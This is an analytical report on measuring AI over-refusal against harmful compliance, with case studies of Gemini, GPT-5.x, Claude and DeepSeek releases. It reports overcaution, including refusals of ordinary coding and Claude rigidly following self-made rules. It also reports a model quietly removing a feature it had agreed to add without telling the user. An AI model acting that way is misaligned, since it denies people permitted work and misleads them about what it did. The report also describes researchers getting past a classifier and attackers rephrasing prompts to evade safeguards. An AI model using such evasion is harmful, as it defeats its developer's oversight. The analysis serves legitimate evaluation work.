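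A more serious problem is the assumption that the two bell curves have the same width. Harmful requests range from blunt demands for a bomb recipe to carefully disguised ones, so their perceived risk may well vary more. If their curve were one and a half times as wide as the benign curve, the old model would reach a harmful compliance rate of 6.2% just by raising its threshold until its over-refusal rate was 2%. Candidate A's 6% would then be almost no improvement. To check, the evaluator can make the old model stricter and looser, for instance with different system prompts, plot both rates for each setting and draw a line through the points. If the new model's harmful compliance rate is below that line at the same over-refusal rate, its discrimination has improved, whatever the shape of the bell curves.

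### How many refusals one harmful answer is worth

Deciding whether candidate A is better overall requires two more numbers: the share of requests that are harmful, and how much worse a harmful answer is than an unnecessary refusal. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, so that 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 benign ones. The old model refuses 990 benign requests and gives 2 harmful answers. Candidate A refuses 198 benign requests and gives 6 harmful answers. Switching to A therefore prevents 792 unnecessary refusals and adds 4 harmful answers, which is 198 fewer refusals for each additional harmful answer. A is worse overall only if one harmful answer counts for more than about 198 unnecessary refusals.

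Candidate B gives 12 harmful answers, ten more than the old model, so its break-even point is about 79 refusals per harmful answer. Nobody should prefer B to candidate A, but someone who thinks a harmful answer is as bad as 50 refusals should prefer B to the old model, even though B is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, the break-even point is

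(1 − p)/p × (fall in r)/(rise in h).

The result depends heavily on p. If one request in a thousand is harmful, candidate A's break-even point rises to almost 2,000 refusals, and if one in ten is harmful, it falls to 18. A chatbot for schoolchildren and a bare model sold to programmers probably have different values of p, so the same change in behavior could be reasonable in one and a mistake in the other.

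Further cuts in refusals also tend to add more harmful answers for each refusal avoided. If the developer raised candidate A's threshold again, to bring over-refusal down from 2% to 1%, harmful compliance would rise from 6% to about 10%. That is 99 fewer refusals and 4 more harmful answers, or only about 25 refusals avoided per additional harmful answer. A developer that keeps cutting refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 Instant, can go from making a good trade to making a bad one while following the same reasoning.

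The rates must also cover the same requests as p, but rates from tests usually don't. Over-refusal tests consist mostly of borderline prompts, because current models don't refuse plainly harmless requests, such as one for a pasta recipe. If borderline prompts make up 5% of benign requests and the old model never refuses the rest, candidate A saves about 40 refusals per 10,000 requests, not 792, and its break-even point drops from 198 to about 10. Tests of harmful requests also favor difficult cases, and correcting for that would raise the break-even point. Multiplying test rates by a guess about real traffic can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

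### What the two rates leave out

The calculation treats all harmful answers as equally bad. Many people would accept one tasteless story about a beheading to spare 198 novelists a refusal, but hardly anyone would accept one usable protocol for a more contagious virus in exchange for 198 fewer refusals. The obvious fix is to do the calculation separately for each category, with a different weight on harmful answers in each. This also prevents an average from hiding a collapse in one category. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the safety group FAR.AI, describes such a collapse, in which Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests for persuasive writing in favor of things like mass murder and human trafficking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it 35% of the time.

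Some requests don't belong clearly to either group. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmless tasks, such as translating or summarizing, with text that broke OpenAI's usage policy. The models produced harmful output for an average of 51% of the texts they were asked to translate. Chu and colleagues count this as a failure, and point out that a translators' code of ethics requires members to turn down such work. But a police analyst or content moderator who has to read an extremist pamphlet in a foreign language would count a refusal as the failure. If the evaluator relabels such a request from harmful to benign, it is used to measure unnecessary refusals instead of harmful compliance, and r, h and d all change even though the model hasn't.

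The calculation also leaves out who is harmed by a refusal. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, a 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview broke the settings for its safety filters and made applications that support survivors of sexual violence unusable. Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, noticed the problem while building one of these applications. The refusals may have been a tiny fraction of Gemini's traffic, but they affected people who were trying to describe an assault.

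Models can also refuse more often for some countries than for others. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* reports an experiment in which members of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models for material critical of governments and political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was one of five repressive governments, including China and Saudi Arabia, as when it was one of five permissive ones, including Japan and Chile. Suzor says nobody knows exactly why. A model with a low overall over-refusal rate could still refuse too often for the people who have most reason to criticize their governments.

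### XSTest and OR-Bench

Over-refusal became a standard measurement only after researchers built tests for it. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, apparently because it reacted to words like "kill" more than to what the user wanted.

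Handwritten prompt sets are usually small, and developers can learn to pass a small fixed set. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then used other models to filter out any that were still harmful. They also included a set of toxic prompts to measure both kinds of error. The models that refused the most toxic prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. In signal detection terms, models at that time differed mostly in their threshold for refusing, so a model that looked safer than its rivals was usually just refusing more prompts of both kinds.

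### Gemini 2.5 Flash

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, it reported a decline in safety and a reason to excuse it. In its automated tests, the April 17 preview violated Google's content policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts containing an image. The later general release did worse. The figures below, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), show changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A plus sign means more violations in the first three rows and an improvement in the last two.

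| Automated test | Preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The card prints these with percent signs but calls them absolute changes in the violation rate, so they are percentage points. Many readers took them as relative changes. OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes the model as producing "4.1% more unsafe text". If Gemini 2.0 Flash had violated policy on 5% of the prompts, a relative increase of 4.1% would bring the rate to 5.2%, while an increase of 4.1 percentage points would bring it to 9.1%.

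As with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google gave no starting rates. But the older model's violation rate can't have been below zero, so the automated grader must have found that the general release violated policy on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts.

Google DeepMind explained that it had trained the Gemini 2.5 models to follow instructions better, which made them more willing to engage with prompts that earlier models might have refused by mistake. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the safety losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The answers judged not egregious were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had explicitly asked for, often in historical fiction and other creative writing. A separate team tested the models with prompts hidden from the developers and found that content safety, including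 child safety, was similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The point about false positives is plausible. An automated grader is unlikely to flag a refusal as a violation, but it can easily wrongly flag a long, acceptable answer about a sensitive subject. A model that refuses less will therefore produce more false positives even if it gives no more harmful answers. The separate team's finding is better evidence for Google's view because developers could not have tuned the model to those prompts, but Google gave no numbers for that finding.

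Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, agreed with Google that there was a trade-off but objected to how little Google had disclosed. He told TechCrunch that Google gave few details of the cases in which the model broke policy, so independent analysts could not tell whether there was a problem. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* (Shapiro, 2025) relays his comments and a Google spokesperson's confirmation that the model did worse on both tests. The question was more pressing because Google was about to open Gemini to children under 13.

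Woodside was right that the published figures could not settle the matter. Assume, in Google's favor, that every failure on the instruction-following test was a needless refusal, so that the general release cut over-refusal by 33.5 points while harmful compliance rose by 8.7. If Gemini 2.0 Flash started with 40% over-refusal and 5% harmful compliance, discrimination rose from about 1.90 to 2.61, and the new model was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it started at 60% and 1%, discrimination fell from about 2.07 to 1.93. Both cases fit the changes Google published. Google could have published the starting rates without much difficulty, and they would have been more useful to critics than the assurance that the failures were not egregious. More than a year later, Google DeepMind's reviewers reached almost the same finding, in nearly the same words, in the card for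 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What SpeechMap added

The evidence on refusals came from SpeechMap, an open research project run by volunteers. It tests whether models will help write contentious speech, sorts their responses into complete, evasive and denied, and scores each model by the share of requests it completes. Shapiro reports that SpeechMap found Gemini 2.5 Flash much less likely to refuse than 2.0 Flash, though her article mistakes the project for one of Google's own tests. TechCrunch's reporters also got Gemini 2.5 Flash to write essays in favor of replacing human judges with AI, weakening due process and letting the government carry out mass surveillance without warrants.

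These results support Google's claim that the model had become more permissive, but they provide little evidence about whether it had become less safe. An essay in favor of AI judges falls under none of the six kinds of harmful content listed in Google's model card, which include hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Under Google's policy, a model that writes more of these essays is making fewer unnecessary refusals, not giving more harmful answers. SpeechMap has no separate set of forbidden requests to measure how often a model complies with harmful ones, so its scores cannot show whether the model got better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

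SpeechMap also uses "regression" in the opposite sense from a system card. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, SpeechMap called its score of 78% a major regression because xAI's models usually complete more than 90% of the requests. xAI then changed the system prompt to reduce refusals and asked for a retest. The reasoning version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%, and the other version's from 77.9% to 97.9%. SpeechMap counts this as its first major success. A safety team would also want to know how many more harmful requests the models answered with the new prompt.

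Measurements of openness don't always agree. At the time of the Grok retest, SpeechMap ranked Mistral second and Anthropic 18th out of 19 developers. The Future of Free Speech, which also scores chatbots on contested political and social subjects, ranked Claude Sonnet 4 third out of eight models and Mistral Medium 3.1 sixth. The two projects tested different models from these companies, which may explain some of the gap, but they also used different prompts and standards. Over-refusal rates and harmful compliance rates both depend on someone's judgment about which requests a model should answer and which it should refuse.

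A model's measured completion rate also depends on the grader. In 2026, to save money, SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o as its judge with Grok 4.1 Fast and regraded 569,000 stored responses. About 5% of the verdicts changed. The overall share of completed requests barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 34.9% to 29.0% and that of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 82.5% to 74.6%. Most of the changes involved evasive responses, where the model neither does the task nor plainly declines. SpeechMap kept the old verdicts and published the differences, so readers can tell that Claude's six-point drop came from the new judge rather than a change in the model.

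### Google's row for unjustified refusals

Google later began to publish the missing side of the comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card, from May 2026, has a row for unjustified refusals where the Gemini 2.5 Flash card had instruction following. Compared with Gemini 3 Flash, text violations fell by 3.9 points and unjustified refusals rose by 0.8, so Google had traded in the opposite direction from 2025. (The card describes the row as a measure of the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which would make a plus sign good news, but it also labels the change "non-egregious", which makes sense only for a loss.)

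Weighing harmful answers against unnecessary refusals requires only these changes, whereas calculating d requires the rates themselves. If 1% of requests were harmful and the test results carried over to real use, Gemini 3.5 Flash's stricter behavior would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks one harmful answer is worse than about 20 unnecessary refusals. That standard is fairly easy to meet, though the test results certainly don't carry over exactly.

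Google DeepMind continued to publish this row, or at least a summary of it, through the summer. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a smaller trade-off in the same direction. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, describes safety and tone as similar to the previous model, "with low unjustified refusals". A low rate is good, but a reader comparing two versions also needs to know whether the rate rose.

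Google published a long safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, as well as a model card. The report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is mostly about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has sections on how much harmful use the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack, but no heading in its chapters on mitigations, misuse or loss of control mentions needless refusals. Those chapters cover biology and security, the subjects where a strict safeguard is most likely to turn away a legitimate researcher. A reader who wants a refusal figure for Argon would have to look in the model card, which Google DeepMind updated on October 13.

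### Safe completions

Both rates depend on the assumption that a model either answers or refuses. In August 2025 OpenAI described a way of training GPT-5 that drops this assumption. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to refuse teaches it to judge the user's intent, which is often impossible to know from a prompt. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details of setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

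OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer instead. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. When asked the engineering version of the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to the professional safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a vendor.

During reinforcement learning, where a model practices and gets a score for each answer, one grader rates the answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two. Suppose a full answer to a risky question is perfectly helpful but scores 0.3 for safety, so its reward is 0.3. A blunt refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so its reward is perhaps 0.1. Safe general advice that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give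 that. But if the full answer were only a mild violation, with a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.7 and the model would learn to give it instead. Training of this kind should therefore eliminate severe failures more reliably than mild ones.

The results fit that expectation. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. They also compared GPT-5 with o3 and found it safer by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also stronger than o3 and differs from it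 in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method.

The biggest effect was on how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A difference that large can outweigh a higher harmful compliance rate. If one model gave unsafe answers to 5% of prompts with o3's mix of severity, and another gave them to 10% with GPT-5's mix, the second would give fewer answers with moderate or high potential for harm, about 1.5% of prompts compared with 2.1%.

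Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, mostly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The automated helpfulness scores need more caution because their four-point scale gives a plain refusal 1 by definition and gives safety education 2. The safe-completion model gained more than a point on malicious prompts, but a model could gain one point just by adding a paragraph of advice to every refusal.

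Safe completions make both usual rates harder to interpret. Over-refusal tends to fall, because a benign request that used to get a refusal now gets at least some general guidance. But a pyrotechnician who used to get the numbers and now gets a vendor checklist is worse off, and a grader who looks only for refusals will miss this. XSTest's separate label for partial refusals is useful here. The main results in Yuan and colleagues' paper give average helpfulness instead of an over-refusal rate, so they can't be used to calculate d.

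The harmful compliance rate can rise or fall. More harmful requests now get a substantive reply, and each reply could include something forbidden. But OpenAI also changed what it forbids. Its old policy required models to refuse prompts that sought anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy's test is whether the answer would meaningfully help someone do harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. An evaluator therefore has to grade both models by the same policy. If the developer no longer believes in the old policy, it should say so and publish the results under both.

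Other developers have adopted parts of the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between answering and refusing where it was and aims to make refusals more useful, so both rates should stay the same. In the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI says it uses similar techniques "for certain domains", apparently citing the OpenAI paper. Its refusal test, carried over from Grok 4, still uses a grading model to decide whether Grok assisted or refused, so a careful partial answer has to be counted as one or the other.

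## Swings between over-refusal and permissiveness

Most developers repeatedly change how readily their models refuse. Typically, a new risk or an embarrassing incident leads a developer to tighten the model or the safeguards around it, and users then complain that it refuses reasonable requests. The next release refuses less, and the developer advertises it as more helpful, but some of its safety scores fall. Each change usually makes one type of error less common, either refusing reasonable requests or complying with harmful ones, and makes the other more common. The developer can therefore truthfully call each change progress, while a critic can truthfully call it a regression.

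A model that starts refusing more or less often may also have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it has, because developers seldom publish both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones for the same change.

### Llama 2 and Claude 2.1

In Meta's own tests, the chat versions of Llama 2, released in July 2023, broke Meta's safety guidelines about as rarely as rival models did, or more rarely. Meta had noticed during training that adding safety data made the model refuse more borderline requests, and XSTest soon showed that Llama 2 refused many safe requests. When Llama 3 came out in April 2024, Meta said it made substantially fewer false refusals.

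Anthropic went through much the same thing with Claude 2.1 in November 2023. Programmers shared a conversation in which the model refused to explain how to kill the Python processes on a server. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, already included a nearly identical request. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to refuse requests near the limits of what it allowed.

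### GPT-5.2 Instant and its correction

GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher than its predecessor on several of OpenAI's safety tests, but users complained to OpenAI that it sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or answered them in a preachy way. OpenAI accepted the complaint in its March 3, 2026 launch announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, and said the new model significantly reduced unnecessary refusals.

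OpenAI illustrated the change with a request for trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant offered to help with the physics, but not with anything meant to help hit a real target accurately, because that could make a weapon more effective. It then gave the formulas for projectile motion and air resistance, and asked whether the request was for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the draw weight, arrow speed and distance, and estimated the maximum range.

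This example shows why the complaint is hard to measure. OpenAI itself says that GPT-5.2 Instant eventually answers the question, so a grader that sorts responses into answers and refusals might count both responses as answers. The over-refusal rate would then stay the same, even though most archers would much prefer the second response. OpenAI's system card put numbers on the safety losses. The trade may have been a good one, but OpenAI only illustrated the gain and gave no over-refusal rate to support its claim.

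### Opus 4.7 and the trouble with counting complaints

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The same month, it released a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to everyone, with an updated classifier for enforcing its acceptable use policy.

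Developers soon complained that the classifier blocked harmless work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes reporting by The Register, gives examples that include ordinary conversations about software, computational structural biology, teaching materials on cybersecurity, and prompts in Russian. Such complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page, where users report bugs, had climbed since October 2025 and passed 30 in April.

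Thirty complaints establish that the problem existed, but they are poor evidence of how common it was, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests the classifier checked that month. If Claude Code had six times as many users in April as in October, six times as many complaints would mean no change in the rate per user. People also report a problem more readily after reading that others have it. No one reports on GitHub that the classifier correctly stopped an attack, and a count of complaints covers only one of the two kinds of error.

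Technical faults, rather than a strict policy, probably caused some of the blocks. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report to Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude among other models, a user reported that even "Write Hello, world!" triggered a usage policy error, which became more frequent as they repeated the prompt. Another report is titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz also found bugs in the deployment and strange refusals that Anthropic had not fully fixed, but still rated the model a substantial improvement on Opus 4.6.

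Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the release followed weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, including one from a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, one of which had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 to cut long delays. The API was unaffected. Complaints can therefore be good evidence of a change without reliably identifying what changed.

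When customers used the API, the classifier sometimes failed to recognize exemptions that Anthropic had already approved for cybersecurity work. This item on The Register's list is more informative than the total because it is an error under Anthropic's own policy, whether or not the policy is a good one.

### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. It also said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards a little too trigger-happy.

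That average combines subjects that the safeguards affected unevenly. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a testing firm, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the newsletter The Batch reported the results in its article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped Fable 5 from answering more than 37% of these exam questions.

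Over the next three months Anthropic tightened the safeguards once and loosened them twice.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect on benign requests | Reported effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More flags in routine coding and debugging, no figure | One known bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier still "generally" triggers, no figure |
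| September | Narrower cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code | No critical-severity bypass found, no rate of missed requests |

In its announcements, Anthropic reported a figure for harmful requests when it made its models stricter and for benign requests when it made them more permissive. Both figures are informative, but each time Anthropic left out the figure for the other kind of request, which would have shown the downside of the change.

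The June change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the new classifier blocked almost nothing harmful that people couldn't already do with other models, but it interrupted programmers' debugging more often.

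Anthropic blocks such requests to maintain what it calls a safety margin. It designed the classifiers to catch requests that are probably benign, so that someone who gets past them has usually reached only harmless material. Under that design, the Amazon bypass was a minor breach of the margin, and the stricter classifier repaired it. The July version therefore enforced Anthropic's rules better but probably caused more needless interruptions for each harm it prevented.

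In July, an ordinary user, Grush (2026), complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude had increasingly misread innocent questions as nefarious over the previous few weeks. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three of those weeks, so at least some of what he noticed may have come from another model.

The August update is the best candidate for a real improvement in telling dangerous queries from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. After the update, questions about lab results and symptoms mostly reached Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

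The missing figure matters a great deal. Suppose the launch classifier flagged 90% of benign biology requests and missed 0.1% of harmful ones. Cutting the first rate by 85% would bring it to 13.5%. If the classifier were no better than before at separating the two groups, the formula for d implies that it would now miss about 24% of harmful requests. To keep the misses at 0.1%, d would have to rise from about 1.8 to 4.2. Anthropic may well have achieved something like that, because a question about a blood test is easy to tell from one about redesigning a virus, and the launch classifier was hardly designed to separate them. But these starting rates are invented, and only Anthropic has the real ones.

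The 60% drop reported in September reflects both a better classifier and a more permissive policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. In June, getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities counted as a bypass serious enough to lead to export controls. A grader who applied June's policy to both versions would count some of the newly permitted answers as violations. Anthropic also describes the drop inconsistently, in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions, which would include correct ones.

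The size of the drop also depends on which version is the baseline. Anthropic measured the 60% against the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, presumably the stricter ones from June 30. If the June 30 change had raised interventions by half, the drop since launch would be only 40%. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

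### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that applied without notice to requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, preserved the original system card passage, which says these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to make its answers less effective: altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which changes behavior by training a small number of weights).

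Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limits would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. AI developers probably use it far more than average, which would lower that share. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

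*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours and came from people with different aims. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said that secretly losing access to the best tools was appalling, and called the policy anti-science and therefore anti-safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, said it would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

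Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued that the restriction was unsafe by its own standards. Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and one company would gain power over the rest. Willison quotes Howard's alternative proposal that the leading lab stop using its top model for frontier work and let others have it. Howard's argument assumes that rivals with the model would not overtake the leader and advance the frontier themselves, which seems doubtful. Still, his objection was to who could use the model, and a notice on the screen would not resolve it.

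On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Anthropic acknowledged that the correction, which made the safeguard visible, led to more false positives. When a safeguard is visible, an attacker can see at once whether a particular wording got through and keep rephrasing until one does, so the classifier has to catch a wide band of similar requests, including innocent ones. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and expected very few false positives. The visible version was therefore worse as measured by over-refusal rate, even though it was the one that told users the truth.

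Neither the over-refusal rate nor the harmful-compliance rate would have revealed the hidden limits, because a deliberately weakened answer isn't a refusal or harmful compliance. An outside evaluator who sent 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have had about a 74% chance of never hitting the limits. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a researcher could never know whether a particular request was affected. After the change, one commenter on that post was checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper when the request was sent to Opus 4.8. The work was so good that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

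The protest began because of a paragraph in the system card, not because anyone had noticed bad answers. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, since otherwise the limits might have lasted much longer. But Anthropic told users that some answers would be worse without saying which ones, so they had reason to suspect any bad answer about AI research. Anthropic revised the paragraph on June 11 and recorded the replacement in a changelog, but the exact original wording is now available only in old copies or quotations.

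*One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a new round of accusations in November. Pietro Schirano, a developer, said that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research at every stage. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, which left it about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas. Some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 card.

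When a limit is built in during training, no classifier fires and the user sees no notice. If Fable 5.2 writes disappointing kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips, a programmer can't tell from the answer whether the problem is hard, the model made a mistake, or Anthropic held back the skill. Anthropic could find out by comparing the model with a version trained without the limit.

Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", meaning that Claude followed rules it had made for itself during long tasks too rigidly. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper AI, said that Claude had agreed to add a racial filter to his product, then removed it without telling him. If his account is right, a flat refusal would have been better than pretending to comply, and the change was a failure of honesty even though many people would be glad to see the filter go.

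### When critics call more refusal the regression

Howard and Lambert thought a restriction on AI research made the world less safe. Other critics of stricter models don't accept that the forbidden answers were harmful. In May 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its R1 reasoning model to R1-0528, which it advertised as reasoning better and making up fewer facts. The pseudonymous developer who runs SpeechMap tested the update on contentious political requests and called it a big step backwards for free speech. The new version was the most restrictive DeepSeek model yet on criticism of the Chinese government. It could name the internment camps in Xinjiang as an example of human rights abuses, but when asked about them directly it often gave the government's position.

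The model evidently had the information, so the R1-0528 update changed what it would say. Chinese rules forbid AI services to produce content that threatens state power or national unity. The update probably lowered the harmful compliance rate as those rules define harm, but it raised the over-refusal rate by SpeechMap's standard, which treats the same requests as legitimate. A better classifier or a larger test can't resolve that disagreement, because the two sides differ on which requests a model should refuse. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who objected to the update and had enough computing power could keep running the older version, an option Claude's users don't have.

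A milder dispute concerned copyright. *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026) reports that around October 27, 2026, Anthropic added a server-side rule to Claude Code's prompt that told Opus 5.5 not to recreate specific existing video games. Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed that the rule had already blocked legitimate tasks, including security research, and asked developers to report false positives. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) relays complaints that the rule also stopped commissioned work and allowed no exemption.

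Refusing to copy a game protects its owner when someone else wants to sell the copy, but it protects nobody when a studio wants a new version of its own game. The rule can therefore be an improvement for copyright holders and a regression for developers with permission. It has little to do with the dangers that most safety tests cover. It was also added to Claude Code's prompt without a new model release, so a test of Opus 5.5 without that prompt would miss it.

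## Reasons for discounting a measured drop

Claude Code's copyright rule made a product stricter without changing the model. When a model's own safety score falls, developers cite similar protections outside the model, among other reasons for discounting the drop. In the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI acknowledged five losses from GPT-5.2 Instant and gave a reason to discount each. Two had low statistical significance, so they might have been noise. For the loss on sexual content, OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's safeguards outside the model. For the two losses on self-harm tests, it cited experiments with real users that had shown no increase in bad answers. Google DeepMind often says that people who reread the flagged answers found them acceptable or only mildly bad.

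Any of these reasons can be right, but a reason has to explain why the score dropped, and something equally true of the older model can't. An existing filter protected the older model too, and a grader that is too strict was probably too strict with both. Developers also usually choose their explanation after seeing the result. A company that can pick from noise, outside safeguards, mild answers and real-world data will find a reason to dismiss almost any drop, so the reason it gives needs separate evidence.

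### Other safeguards compensate

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Opus 5 without a system prompt, but fewer with the claude.ai prompt. Both tests left out the other protections Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time probes. The table also includes Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Model | Harmful compliance, API | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
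|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
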